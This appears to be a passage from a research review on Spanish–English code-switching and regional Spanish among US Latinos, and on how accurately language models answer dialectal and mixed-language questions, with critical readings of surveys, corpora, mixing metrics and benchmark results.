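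By 2013 she had abandoned that test because pronunciation varies too much in both switches and borrowings. She now thinks she misclassified many single words in 1980. In her later view, a lone English noun that follows Spanish grammar is nearly always a borrowing, even if the speaker uses it only once, which linguists call a nonce borrowing. She can also account for "compré un car nuevo" this way. If "car" is a borrowing, the sentence contains no switch, so it can't break a rule about switches.

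Myers-Scotton would call the same "car" an inserted switch. Other critics argue that words can be integrated to different degrees, so an English noun might follow Spanish word order and still be less integrated into Spanish than "lonche". Poplack's answer risks being circular if analysts call a word a borrowing because it would otherwise violate the constraint. She says they should instead compare how such words behave with how native words and longer switches do across a whole community. That is possible with hundreds of examples, but it can't show whether "appointment" in one typed question is a borrowing or a switch.

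### How common mixing is

Most Latinos in the United States say they mix Spanish and English. *Latinos' Views of and Experiences With the Spanish Language* (Mora and Lopez, 2023) reports that 63% of the 3,029 Latino adults in an August 2022 Pew survey said they spoke Spanglish at least sometimes, and 40% said they did so often. The share who spoke it at least sometimes was 72% among the US-born children of immigrants or of people born in Puerto Rico, and 45% among later generations. In a 2009 Pew analysis, the share was 70% among Hispanics aged 16 to 25 (Krogstad, 2020).

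In *Why is Spanglish more popular than Spanish and English among US Hispanics*, Beniflah and Estacolchic surveyed 400 Hispanics aged 18 to 34, who reported using Spanglish more often than either Spanish or English at home, at work, at school and with friends. This was marketing research, and Estacolchic is head of marketing at Chispa, a company in the Match dating group. The age limit also excludes older immigrants, who may depend most on Spanish.

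Recorded speech contains far less mixing than these answers might suggest. In the Bangor Miami Corpus, the most widely used collection, fewer than 6% of utterances contain a switch within the sentence. Researchers recorded the corpus between 2008 and 2011. It contains 56 informal conversations among 84 speakers, about 35 hours and 265,000 words, according to *Enhancing Code-Switching Research Through Comparable Corpora* (Vanhaverbeke, Enghels and colleagues, 2025).

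Even that figure depends on how researchers count. *Re-evaluating the Word Token for Bilingual Speech Processing* (Pattichis, LaCasse and Torres Cacoullos, 2026) cites two published counts of switched utterances in the same bilingual corpus, 2,527 out of 43,327 (5.8%) and 3,923 out of 42,854 (9.2%).

The surveys and recordings can both be accurate. A person who switches twice in an hour-long conversation can truthfully say they often speak Spanglish, even though nearly every sentence they say is entirely in Spanish or entirely in English. Some respondents may also have been thinking of borrowed words, which a count of switches leaves out.

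How speakers mix the two languages also varies by place, but the recordings cover few places. The Miami corpus was still the only freely available collection of spontaneous Spanish–English conversation when Vanhaverbeke and colleagues described their new one, recorded in El Paso in 2022. Most other collections consist of interviews, in which people may speak more carefully.

### Two ways to measure it

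Researchers who test language models need to say how mixed a text is, and they usually count words. The Code-Mixing Index combines the share of words outside the main language with the number of switches:

Code-Mixing Index = (*N* − *m* + *s*) / *N*

Here *N* is the number of words, *m* the number in the main language and *s* the number of switch points, meaning places where the next word is in the other language. The switch-point fraction counts only the switches, as a share of the gaps between words:

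Switch-point fraction = *s* / (*N* − 1)

"Necesito renovar mi driver's license antes de mi appointment" has nine words, six of them Spanish. The language changes after the first "mi", after "license" and after the second "mi", which makes three switch points.

Code-Mixing Index = (9 − 6 + 3) / 9 = 0.67

Switch-point fraction = 3 / 8 = 0.375

The index has other versions, so a score means little without its formula. One version leaves out the switch points and gives 3/9, or 0.33. Another keeps them but divides by 2*N*, which gives 6/18, also 0.33 in this case. It uses 2*N* because dividing by *N* can give a score above 1. A four-word sentence that changed language after every word would score (4 − 2 + 3) / 4 = 1.25.

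The result also depends on what counts as a borrowing. If "appointment" counts as one, the sentence has seven Spanish words and two switch points, so the index falls to 0.44 and the switch-point fraction to 0.25. If "driver's license" counts as well, both measures fall to zero. Two teams could therefore calculate correctly and still score the same sentence differently, one as heavily mixed and the other as plain Spanish.

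Pattichis and colleagues also object to the switch-point fraction because people aren't equally likely to switch in every gap between words. They studied 9,375 switches of more than one word in conversations from New Mexico. Only 12% came inside an intonation unit, a short stretch of speech with a single melody, and the rest came at the boundaries between units, sentences or speakers. Dividing by the number of gaps between words therefore makes communities look more alike than they are.

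In two collections of Spanish–English speech that they cite, speakers switched languages at about 6% and 2% of the gaps between words. The license question has a much higher rate, though the comparison is a little unfair because the collections include long stretches in one language. Still, a test made up entirely of sentences like the license question would be far more mixed than ordinary bilingual conversation.

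### Do people mix when they type to a machine?

How much people mix languages depends on the listener. In Poplack's earlier research, one fluent bilingual switched four times as often with another Puerto Rican as with an outsider. *Bilingual Competence* reports that Poplack was far less successful than Pedraza at getting people to code-switch. A chatbot has no ethnicity or neighborhood, so it's unclear whether users would treat it as an insider.

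The closest experiment is in *Strategies of Code-switching in Human-Machine Dialogs* (Geckt, Fricke and Wintner, 2025). US residents who said they were fluent in Spanish exchanged typed directions around a map with a chatbot built on GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. The instructions didn't mention mixing languages. When the researchers left the chatbot's replies unaltered, about 8% of participants' messages contained both Spanish and English, a rate not far from that in recorded speech.

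Bilingual speakers mix languages much more when they are invited to. Geckt and colleagues compare their results with a 2020 experiment in which Ahn and colleagues titled the task "Charlemos en Spanglish!" (let's chat in Spanglish) and told people they could mix. In the three versions of that task they compared, between 37% and 44% of messages were mixed. A researcher who collects test questions this way will get plenty of mixed text but will learn little about how often people mix unprompted.

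Participants also mixed the languages more when the chatbot did. In a second experiment, the researchers told it to write in Spanish and then, for three groups, replaced some of its Spanish nouns with English ones. Those groups produced 58, 103 and 110 phrases like "el fork", which combine a Spanish article with an English noun. Participants who saw only Spanish replies produced 17.

Spanish–English bilinguals often use the masculine "el" with English nouns, whatever the gender of the Spanish word. "El spoon" is common even though "cuchara" (spoon) is feminine, but "la fork" sounds wrong because "tenedor" (fork) is masculine. In an experiment where people followed a route with a chatbot, those whose chatbot wrote phrases like "la fork" rated their enjoyment at 75 out of 100, compared with 86 for those whose chatbot used only Spanish, and found it harder to communicate. Those whose chatbot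 wrote phrases like "el spoon" enjoyed the task about as much as the Spanish-only group and followed the route more accurately.

Even with natural grammar, enjoyment fell to 78 when the chatbot replaced both masculine and feminine nouns with English ones and kept the matching Spanish articles, perhaps because that meant about twice as many English words. A chatbot that imitates its users' mixing could annoy them by overdoing it.

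The most recent experiment, *Beyond Bilingual* (Bush, Minnaar and colleagues, 2026), found less mixing. It observed 42 university students in Curaçao and Aruba, where many people use Dutch, English, Spanish and the local Creole, Papiamentu or Papiamento. Each student had two five-minute conversations with GPT-5.5 or Llama 4 Maverick, one about university and one about local food and culture. Only 13 of their 479 messages (2.7%) contained more than one language.

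The students more often changed language between messages, and English dominated both conversations. The study's design probably encouraged this, because the chatbot always opened in English and had instructions to answer entirely in the language of the latest message. Most of the students speak the Creole with family and friends, but two-thirds named English as the language they use most with AI. Students who were more familiar with AI changed language less. People may learn with experience to stick to one language, but a correlation among 35 students is weak evidence for that.

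Bush and colleagues also cite research by Choi and colleagues, who found that multilingual users avoided languages they didn't expect a conversational agent to understand and changed how they spoke after it failed. If immigrants do the same, records of their chats would understate how much they mix Spanish and English elsewhere. A test based on those records would also miss people who stopped writing the way they usually do because it hadn't worked.

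There is very little evidence on how Spanish-speaking immigrants in the United States mix the two languages. About three-quarters of the participants in the map experiments were born in the United States, and most considered Spanish their weaker language. Only 62 people across both experiments said they were born in Latin America or the Caribbean, and the researchers didn't report their mixing separately. Describing a route also differs from asking about an immigration form, when the user may be worried, want to sound formal, or copy English terms from a letter. There appears to be no published count of how often immigrants mix languages in their own questions to chatbots.

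In the East Harlem study, people who learned English as adults seldom switched mid-sentence, and the tags they favored, such as "you know", have little use in a typed question. Across the whole group, 141 of the 175 single-noun switches were from Spanish into English. Immigrants' mixed questions may therefore mostly be Spanish sentences with one or two English nouns, such as "green card" or "appointment", and those nouns will often name what the person is asking about.

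## Do models handle regional Spanish as well as standard Spanish?

Models handle the vocabulary of Spain better than that of Latin America. But the few available results suggest that models lose little accuracy when someone writes in regional Spanish, at least if the spelling is standard. Most of this evidence comes from models that were small or already old by 2026, and hardly any of it concerns Spanish as people write it in the United States.

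### The gap between English and standard Spanish

Models may have trouble with regional Spanish partly because they have trouble with Spanish in general. The most direct comparison of their English and Spanish is *Leaderboard ODESIA*, a public ranking by UNED, Spain's national distance-learning university, which scores models on matched tasks in both languages. UNED reports an average gap of 20% in favor of English in its summary, with a standard error of four points, and 18% in its table of results.

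The 20% gap is between adjusted scores, so it doesn't mean models get 20% fewer answers right in Spanish. On the ten core tasks, the best raw scores average 0.61 out of 1 in Spanish and 0.60 in English. UNED adjusts scores for each task's difficulty, which it estimates by running simple programs that use no knowledge of language. This is sensible because a score of 0.80 means less on a task where a simple program gets 0.70 than on one where it gets 0.40. But the adjustment can turn a tiny difference into a huge one. On a task that involves finding mentions of disabilities, the best raw scores are 0.79 in Spanish and 0.80 in English, and the adjusted gap is 71%.

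Most of the tasks involve labeling text, for example as sexist or as propaganda. Two involve answering questions, and one favors Spanish by 19% while the other favors English by 22%. The leaderboard has no date, but its newest models, such as Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, are small ones from 2024. The 20% figure therefore does not reliably show how much worse a current chatbot would answer a question about Medicaid in Spanish than in English.

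Models sometimes answer more accurately in Spanish than in English. Karmim, Pino and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Wikidata for Geographically Informed Sociocultural Bias Dataset Creation*, wrote more than 23,000 multiple-choice questions about the culture of 20 Latin American countries. On the questions about Spanish-speaking countries, all nine models tested did better in Spanish, by 0.7 to 4.7 percentage points. The English versions were machine translations, which may have lowered the English scores by a point or two. Still, the result suggests that the better language depends partly on the subject, and models could well do better in English on questions about US agencies.

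### Which countries' words do models know?

The largest test of regional vocabulary is *Evaluating Geographic Lexical Knowledge in Large Language Models Across 21 Spanish-Speaking Countries* (Kawasaki, 2026; revised October 2026). Kawasaki tested ten models in two formats on 934 items from VARILEX, a database in which linguists record the words people in each country use for the same thing.

In the yes-no format, the prompt told the model that it was from a particular country and asked whether it usually used a certain expression for a certain meaning. There were 10,164 of these questions, or 484 per country. The score, F1, runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the model's "yes" answers that were right with the share of expressions used in the country that it answered "yes" to. A model that never correctly answers "yes" scores 0. However, a model can score fairly well by answering "yes"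 every time. If people in a country use half the expressions on the list, this would give it a score of 0.67.

In the 16,637 multiple-choice questions, the model saw all the alternatives together and could pick more than one. Kawasaki measured how far its choices overlapped with the correct ones. Suppose people in a country use "autobús" and "guagua" for a bus, and the model picks "guagua" and "colectivo". The two sets contain three different words and share one, so the overlap is 1/3. Guessing would also produce some overlap, so Kawasaki adjusted the scores for how easy each question was to guess. After the adjustment, Llama 3.1 8B fell from joint second place among the ten models to eighth.

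Spain had the highest score for eight models in the yes-no format and for nine in multiple choice. Chile came last in multiple choice for every model. The table gives the scores of the two models with the best adjusted multiple-choice results, for Spain, Chile and several places that many US Spanish speakers or their families come from. The two formats use different scales, so scores are comparable only within a column.

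| Place | GPT-4o, yes-no | GPT-4o, multiple choice | Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, yes-no | Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| Mexico | 0.74 | 0.39 | 0.74 | 0.39 |
| Guatemala | 0.71 | 0.35 | 0.72 | 0.35 |
| Dominican Republic | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| Cuba | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| El Salvador | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.69 | 0.30 |
| Puerto Rico | 0.61 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.26 |
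| Chile | 0.41 | 0.15 | 0.47 | 0.15 |

Both models did better on Mexican usage than on Cuban, Salvadoran or Puerto Rican usage, so an average for "Latin American Spanish" would overstate how well they handle the Spanish of many users in Miami, Washington or Orlando. Chile's low scores are surprising because it has the fourth-largest amount of Spanish text in the online collection that Kawasaki used as a rough measure of training data. He points out that Chilean vocabulary is among the furthest from Spain's.

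The question format changed the countries' ranking considerably. GPT-4o's score for Colombia was the second highest of the 21 countries on yes-no questions but the third lowest in multiple choice. For six of the ten models, the countries' ranks in one format had almost no relationship to their ranks in the other. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored zero on the yes-no questions for 15 countries, including Cuba and Puerto Rico, but was near the middle of the ten models in multiple choice. It could clearly recognize some Cuban words, so it may have tended to answer "no" because the prompt asked a computer program whether it usually used a word. A single ranking of countries by how well models handle their Spanish is therefore suspect, although Spain led in both formats.

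None of the ten models was its developer's strongest when Kawasaki revised the paper, and newer ones may do better. He also treated each country's Spanish as uniform, though it varies within every country. His list of 21 includes Puerto Rico and Equatorial Guinea but not the mainland United States, so the test can't show whether a model can identify "biles" as a word people use in Houston.

A smaller test gave a similar result for Spain and a different one for Chile. Mayor-Rocher, Pozo and colleagues (2025), in *Es igual pero no es lo mismo*, wrote 30 multiple-choice questions, 20 on grammar and ten on vocabulary. They told nine models to answer as a native speaker of each of seven varieties. One question was whether "vístete y corre" or "vístete y córrele" (get dressed and run) sounds more natural, and the expected answer for Mexico and Central America was "córrele". All nine models did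 best on the Spanish of Spain. GPT-4o, the strongest, got these results:

| Variety | GPT-4o's correct answers out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Spain | 29 |
| River Plate (Argentina and Uruguay) | 28 |
| Chile | 24 |
| Mainland Caribbean | 22 |
| Andes | 21 |
| Caribbean islands | 21 |
| Mexico and Central America | 21 |

Thirty questions are enough to detect a large difference. GPT-4o's eight-question lead on Spain over Mexico and Central America is unlikely to be luck, especially since the other eight models also did best on Spain. The nine results are not independent, however, because every model answered the same questions, and a few badly chosen ones would have affected them all. Smaller differences mean very little, especially on vocabulary, where a single question changes the score by ten percentage points. Even across all 30 questions, if they were a random sample of a variety's features,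 21 right answers would be compatible with a true rate of about 52% to 83%, which includes GPT-4o's 80% (24 out of 30) for Chile.

Mayor-Rocher and colleagues warn that the test has few questions and that some may not represent the varieties well. For example, Mexico and Central America count as one variety, and the expected word for a bus there was "colectivo" or "bus", although many Mexicans would say "camión". The test has no US variety. It also has no scores from human speakers. In *Spanish is not just one*, IPTC (2025), the Madrid research center behind the questions, suggests giving them to people too, which would show whether a Salvadoran gets 30 out of 30.

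In Karmim and colleagues' test, all nine models also scored higher on factual questions about Spain than on those about Spanish-speaking Latin America, by between 2.2 and 10.3 points. Even PatagonIA, a model specialized in Chilean Spanish, got 86.9% on Spain and 82.0% on Latin America. The paper's conclusion describes this as better performance "in Iberian Spanish", but the test did not ask the same questions in two dialects. The two sets of questions covered different subjects and may have differed in difficulty.

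### Answering correctly when the user writes it

Knowing who uses a word is different from understanding it in a question. A model might not know that Puerto Ricans call a bus a "guagua" and still answer "¿a qué hora pasa la guagua para el hospital?" (what time does the "guagua" to the hospital come?), because the rest of the sentence makes the meaning clear. A model could also correctly choose "guagua" in a vocabulary quiz and then give a Puerto Rican in Orlando the wrong bus timetable. Knowledge of regional usage matters most when a chatbot has to work out where someone is from or should reply in words that person would use. Checking whether its answers are correct requires a separate test, with the same question written in both standard and regional Spanish.

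The closest thing to such a test for Spanish is *Lost in Variation?* (Bengoetxea, Gonzalez-Dios and Agerri, 2025). It tests inference, which means deciding whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it, or does neither. For example, "Ana has never had a license" contradicts "Ana renewed her license in March". The team used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to translate 621 such pairs from Basque into standard Spanish and checked the translations by hand. Six people, two from Cuba and one each from Ecuador, Uruguay, Andalusia and Tenerife, then rewrote the sentences as they would say them.

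The best result came from Llama 3.1 70B, a 2024 model, with a prompt that explained the task in detail. Llama got 77.29% right in standard Spanish and 75.52% in the regional versions. Google's Gemma 2 27B fell from 76.97% to 74.56%.

Even these small drops may overstate the effect. Some writers had supplied several versions of a sentence, so the regional set had 666 items and did not exactly match the standard set. When the researchers removed the extra versions, Llama's regional score rose to 77.13%, or 479 correct answers out of 621, compared with 480 in standard Spanish.

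Bengoetxea and colleagues nevertheless report a highly significant difference (*p* < 0.001), but a difference of one item can't be significant. They used a chi-square test of independence, so the low *p*-value may instead reflect a model's tendency to get the same items right in both versions.

The scores imply that Llama got only about 24 of the 45 repeats right. The paper's examples of these extra versions respell words to match a local pronunciation, such as "digamo" and "digamoj" for "digamos" (let's say). XLM-RoBERTa, an older kind of model that classifies text, also had more trouble with writers who respelled words ("mihma" for "misma") than with the Ecuadorian and Uruguayan writers, who mostly changed vocabulary and kept standard spelling. The writers worked on different sentences, so some may have had harder ones. But if spelling is the main problem, the result is mildly reassuring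 for typed questions, since people who drop an "s" in speech usually still write it.

The test could also overstate or understate the effect of regional Spanish. The instructions asked for informal as well as regional language, so part of any drop could come from slang. Some writers found it difficult to add any regional features, and many of the changes were mild, such as "pude" for "he podido" (both mean "I was able to"). Handling changes like these doesn't show that a model would handle a word like "aseguranza" (insurance).

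The prompt mattered more than the dialect in some cases. With a prompt that gave no examples, Llama's score fell from 62.16% to 54.27%. That prompt may be closer to real use, because ordinary users don't give a chatbot worked examples. But it also required a one-word answer from a list of technical labels, which people don't ask for when they have a question about a license.

The study's Basque results show that its method can detect a large dialect gap. Gemma's best score fell from 68.28% in standard Basque to 60.39% on matched regional items. Basque dialects differ more from the standard than Spanish ones do, and models are trained on much less Basque, so better results for Spanish were to be expected.

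### Evidence from English and Vietnamese

More careful tests exist for African American English, the dialect that many Black Americans speak. In *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks*, Lin, Mao and colleagues (2024) hired 13 speakers of the dialect to rewrite 1,216 problems from existing tests of programming, mathematics, logic and planning without changing the right answers. Other speakers checked that the rewrites sounded natural, and people who did not speak the dialect checked that no essential information was missing. The researchers ran the models between September and December 2024.

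| Model | Standard English | African American English |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 89.2% | 86.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.5% | 81.0% |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 71.6% |
| GPT-4o, told to reason step by step | 82.6% | 78.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 66.3% | 59.9% |

Every model did worse in the dialect, and the difference was statistically significant for all but one, a small Llama model. GPT-4o's score dropped 11.6 points, but about 80% of its extra failures came from problems about planning tasks that can run at the same time, where its score fell from 78.3% to 31.2%. Without those problems, its overall drop would have been about three points. o1-preview, which OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering, dropped 2.6 points. Later reasoning models would probably do at least as well, although Lin and colleagues could not test them.

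When the researchers told models to rephrase the problem in standard English before solving it, the models' scores generally improved but stayed below what they scored on the standard version without that instruction.

Lin and colleagues also tested whether the models did worse on the dialect only because the text was unfamiliar. They added typing errors to the standard problems until the models found them as hard to predict as the dialect versions. The larger models still did worse on the dialect, so unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain the gap. In one case, GPT-4o treated "you gon' write a python function" followed by a name as a general statement rather than an instruction to give the function that name. Something similar could happen in Spanish when a user asks "ya califico para Medicaid" without question marks.

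They then used a computer program to insert typical features of the dialect into the standard problems, and scores fell less than with the human rewrites. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) also used such a program, to alter three large sets of multiple-choice questions according to the grammar of several English dialects. Models did worse than in standard English in nearly all cases, and the drop might have been larger with questions written by real speakers. A Spanish test that just swaps "conducir" for "manejar" could also underestimate how much scores drop.

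The most recent comparable results are for Vietnamese. *How Robust Are LLMs to Vietnamese Dialects?* (2026) tested ten models on 400 standard items that people had rewritten for each of six dialect groups. Performance was 2.82% lower on average than on the standard versions, but it fell by 6.17% and 4.73% for two groups and rose by 0.42% for another. An overall figure for regional Spanish could likewise hide a serious problem for one group, such as Hondurans.

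These studies make it plausible that a dialect gap exists in Spanish too, perhaps of a few points, but its size can't be determined from them. African American English differs from standard English in grammar that can change how a sentence reads, such as double negatives and dropped forms of "to be", while the best-measured grammatical changes in US Spanish rarely affect meaning. Much of what counts as regional Spanish, including "manejar", also appears in newspapers and on government websites somewhere. Both facts should make the gap smaller in Spanish. English-influenced meanings, as in "aplicar", could make it larger, and they have no close parallel in African American English. Lin and colleagues caution that their results may not carry over to other dialects, and the problems they used are also very different from a question about food stamps.

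### What exists for US Spanish

The broadest set of Spanish tests also leaves out US Spanish. *La Leaderboard* (Grandury, Aula-Blasco and colleagues, 2025) combines 66 datasets to rank 50 models. Only 22 of the datasets are in Spanish, and the rest are in Catalan, Basque and Galician. The Spanish ones include the varieties of Spain, Mexico, Argentina, Chile and Uruguay, but nothing specifically from Central America, the Caribbean or the United States. More than half of the 66 contain material originally written in the language they test, and a native speaker wrote or checked the labels or text in every one, which makes them better than raw machine translation. But they don't contain the same questions in different varieties, so if a model did worse on a Mexican dataset than on one from Spain, the Mexican questions might be harder.

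A better test could draw on *MessIRve* (Valentini, Cotik and colleagues, 2024), a dataset of about 730,000 Spanish search queries collected from Google's autocomplete suggestions for different Spanish-speaking regions. The queries reflect what people type, including local words. However, the dataset tests whether a search system finds the right Wikipedia text, and a system can do that and still give a bad answer.

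No published test appears to give a model the same question in standard Spanish and in US Spanish and compare the answers. The closest results are Kawasaki's scores for Puerto Rico, but they cover vocabulary used on the island, not the Spanish a Puerto Rican writes after ten years in Orlando. Bengoetxea and colleagues' two Cuban writers are relevant to Miami, but their task was to make standard sentences sound more local, not to ask about things they needed.

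The evidence is indirect, but it gives some reason to trust models with a question like "¿cómo renuevo mi licencia de manejar?" In the one Spanish test with matched sentences, a 2024 model did almost as well with regional wording as with standard wording. There is much less reason to trust models when a familiar word has an unfamiliar meaning, such as "soporto" for "I support" in a question about taxes, and none of these studies tested a question like that.

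## Do models answer less accurately when a question mixes languages?

Models usually answer a mixed question a little less accurately than the same question in English. But someone who speaks little English has to choose between a mixed question and a Spanish one, and the few tests that compare those two mostly found that including English words either didn't reduce accuracy or improved it. Researchers have tested mixed questions more often than regional Spanish. They have nearly always used a computer program to mix the languages, and their questions come from trivia, exams and math problems, not from people dealing with clinics or immigration papers.

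### Mixed questions compared with English

*Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?* (Winata, Anugraha and colleagues, 2026) introduces CodeMixQA, the most detailed test that includes Spanish. Its 1,000 factual questions come from SimpleQA Verified, an English test that is deliberately hard. One question asks for the exact date of birth of the Algerian artist Mohammed Racim. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 rewrote every question as a mixture of English and each of 12 other languages. Four of the languages, including Hindi, appear both in their own script and in Roman letters, which makes 16 variants of each question.

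GPT-5.2 wrote four mixed-language versions of each question. In the "random" version, it could replace any words, up to half of the question. In the "natural" version, it was told to make the mixture sound fluent. The third version kept English grammar and inserted Spanish words, and the fourth kept Spanish grammar and inserted English words. A native Spanish speaker rated the naturalness of 100 questions in each version from 1 to 5. The table gives the Spanish results, with scores out of 100.

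| Version | Naturalness | GPT-4.1 | GPT-OSS 120B | Llama 3.3 70B | Mean of 11 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English original | – | 40.1 | 28.3 | 19.5 | 16.9 |
| Random | 4.41 | 37.3 | 23.1 | 17.1 | 14.9 |
| Natural | 4.52 | 37.9 | 22.9 | 17.6 | 15.5 |
| English grammar | 4.02 | 37.8 | 23.8 | 16.8 | 15.3 |
| Spanish grammar | 4.71 | 38.6 | 24.2 | 18.9 | 15.5 |

GPT-4.1 fell from 40.1 in English to an average of 37.9 over the four mixed versions, GPT-OSS 120B from 28.3 to 23.5, and Llama 3.3 70B from 19.5 to 17.6. A score of 40% on 1,000 questions has a margin of error of about three points either way, so a two-point loss on a single version could be chance. But every version used the same questions, which makes the comparison more precise, and all three models scored below their English result on all four versions. Some weaker models lost almost nothing, but their English scores were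 already low. Olmo 3 32B, for example, scored 7.6 both in English and in the Spanish mixtures.

Winata and colleagues report an average drop equal to about 11% of the English score across all the languages. Their tables give an average of 16.9 in English and 14.6 for the mixed versions, a loss of 2.3 points, or 13.5% of the English score. Averaging each model's percentage loss instead gives about 12%, so the reported figure is roughly right, if a little low. For Spanish alone, the averages imply a loss of 1.6 points, or just under 10%.

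The test can measure whether a model that answers a question about an obscure fact correctly in English still does so when the question is partly in Spanish. GPT-4.1's score of 38 doesn't mean that it gets most everyday questions wrong. Few people know the facts tested, such as when Mohammed Racim was born, and a chatbot with a search tool could look them up.

The Spanish rater preferred mixed questions with Spanish grammar, and all three models in the table also did best on them. Questions that began "In which año did" or "Contra quién did" (against whom did) sounded wrong to the rater because they combine pieces of two incompatible sentence structures. Across all the languages, raters also gave the versions with the non-English language's grammar the highest marks (3.88) and those with English grammar the lowest (2.99). However, the models' average score was slightly lower with the non-English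 language's grammar (14.4) than with English grammar (14.9). This could mean that the mixing people find most natural is the hardest for models, but half a point is a tiny difference.

Yang and Chai (2025), in *CodeMixBench*, tested older models on Spanish–English versions of three well-known English tests. MMLU has multiple-choice questions from 57 school and professional subjects, GSM8K has math word problems, and TruthfulQA has questions that invite a common misconception as the answer. GPT-4 Turbo did the mixing. These are the percentages of correct answers for two of the 13 models:

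| Test | GPT-4o, English | GPT-4o, mixed | Llama 3 70B, English | Llama 3 70B, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 85.6 | 86.3 | 77.2 | 79.7 |
| GSM8K | 92.5 | 90.9 | 93.9 | 92.4 |
| TruthfulQA | 81.8 | 77.9 | 70.9 | 68.8 |

The higher scores on mixed MMLU questions probably don't mean that mixing languages helps. Yang and Chai drew the English questions as a separate random sample and filtered the mixed ones for quality, so the mixed set may have been easier. The TruthfulQA comparison is fairer, because the English set contains all 817 questions and, on average across four languages, about 96% of the mixed versions passed the filters. On that test, 12 of the 13 models did worse with mixed questions, GPT-4o by about four points. All 13 did worse on the mixed math problems, although the two strongest GPT models lost less than two points.

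Spanish is one of the easier languages for models to handle in mixed-language questions. GPT-4o got 86.3% on Spanish–English MMLU questions but 70.8% on Tamil–English ones. In CodeMixQA, GPT-4.1 scored 37.9 with Spanish and 33.6 with Toba Batak, an Indonesian language with far less text online. An average over many languages therefore tends to overstate the loss of accuracy for Spanish.

Another test, also called CodeMixBench, consists of programming requests, some of them in Spanglish. The survey *Beyond Monolingual Assumptions* (2025) reports that models score 5–10% lower on it than on English requests.

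### English words in another language

CodeMixQA and Yang and Chai's test both lack a version in plain Spanish, so they can't show whether someone who writes "mi driver's license" would get a better answer by writing "mi licencia de conducir". *Lost in the Mix* (Mohamed, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes that kind of comparison for Arabic, Chinese, French and German, but not Spanish. French is the nearest case because it is closely related to Spanish and models probably see similar amounts of both. According to Yang and Chai, Spanish makes up 4.6% and French 4.3% of Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages that developers often use for training.

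Mohamed and colleagues took questions from three tests that exist in both English and French: MMLU, a reading test and an inference test. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet replace nouns in each version with nouns from the other language, at points where the grammar of both languages allows a switch. They then gave the mixed questions to eight models, mostly from 2024. The table shows the percentage of correct answers across the three tests.

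| Model | English | English with French nouns | French with English nouns | French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 57 | 52 | 55 | 52 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59 | 52 | 52 | 50 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 61 | 56 | 57 | 56 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 | 67 | 68 | 68 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 69 | 65 | 68 | 68 |
| Mean of all eight | 60.5 | 55.5 | 56.3 | 54.5 |

French nouns in an English question lowered every model's score by three to seven points. (The paper's text gives Mistral 7B's loss as about one point, but its table shows five.) English nouns in a French question raised the scores of the six smaller models by one to three points and made no difference to the two largest. The gains were bigger when a model performed poorly in the question's main language. Mistral 7B's score rose from 35% to 48% when Arabic questions contained English nouns.

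If the results for French also hold for Spanish, a large model should answer a Spanish question with a few English nouns about as accurately as one entirely in Spanish. Immigrants seem most likely to type this kind of mix. The model would be less accurate on an English question with Spanish nouns, which some heritage speakers might write, than on one entirely in English.

Mohamed and colleagues also tried two remedies on English questions with foreign nouns. One was an opening sentence telling the model that the text mixed two languages. With French nouns, this raised Qwen 2.5 72B's accuracy from 65% to 71%, above its score in English. But the English questions had no added instruction, so some of the gain may have come from the instruction itself rather than from better handling of French. The same sentence lowered Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy from 67% to 64% with French nouns and from 67% to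 50% with Chinese nouns. A clinic that adds such an instruction to its chatbot could make the answers worse, so it would need to test the instruction on the model it uses.

The other remedy was fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on selected examples. Mohamed and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B about 14,600 exercises in combining an English sentence with its translation to make a mixed sentence. Its score on English questions with French nouns rose by three points, a little under half of what it had lost when the nouns were in French. They describe the gains from fine-tuning as modest but reliable. There are no results for either remedy on sentences whose grammar is French or Spanish, so it is unknown whether they would help with a question like "¿cómo renuevo mi driver's license?"

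### Which baseline matters depends on the user

A woman who grew up in San Antonio speaking both languages can usually ask in English instead, so she could avoid the drop in accuracy that comes with mixing. A man who arrived from Honduras last year may know the term "green card" but can't write the rest of the question in English. He could only ask entirely in Spanish, so mixing hurts him only if the model would have answered the all-Spanish question better.

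*Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (Park, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to supplying the plain Spanish scores that CodeMixQA lacks. The researchers took English questions and two of the mixed versions from CodeMixQA, then used a large Qwen model to translate the questions fully into nine languages, including Spanish. Each model could then answer the same question in English, in the other language, and in two mixtures of them. The table gives averages over the nine languages, for all ten models and for two of the newer ones.

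| Version | Mean of 10 models | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 14.8 | 16.6 | 21.4 |
| English grammar, some words from the other language | 11.3 | 13.3 | 17.0 |
| The other language's grammar, some English words | 8.7 | 10.4 | 13.5 |
| The other language alone | 6.7 | 11.8 | 11.1 |

On average, models scored about six points lower on questions that used the other language's grammar with some English words than on questions in English, but two points higher than on questions entirely in the other language. This resembles the French result. However, three of the ten models, all from the Qwen family, did slightly worse on these mixed questions than on ones entirely in the other language.

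The averages combine Spanish with languages such as Bengali and Toba Batak, and they probably understate how accurately models answer questions written only in Spanish. The models had to answer in English, and the score depends on how many words an answer shares with an English reference answer. A model that wrote "7 de mayo" instead of "May 7" would lose most of the credit for a correct date. A model seems more likely to answer in Spanish when the question contains no English than when it mixes the two languages.

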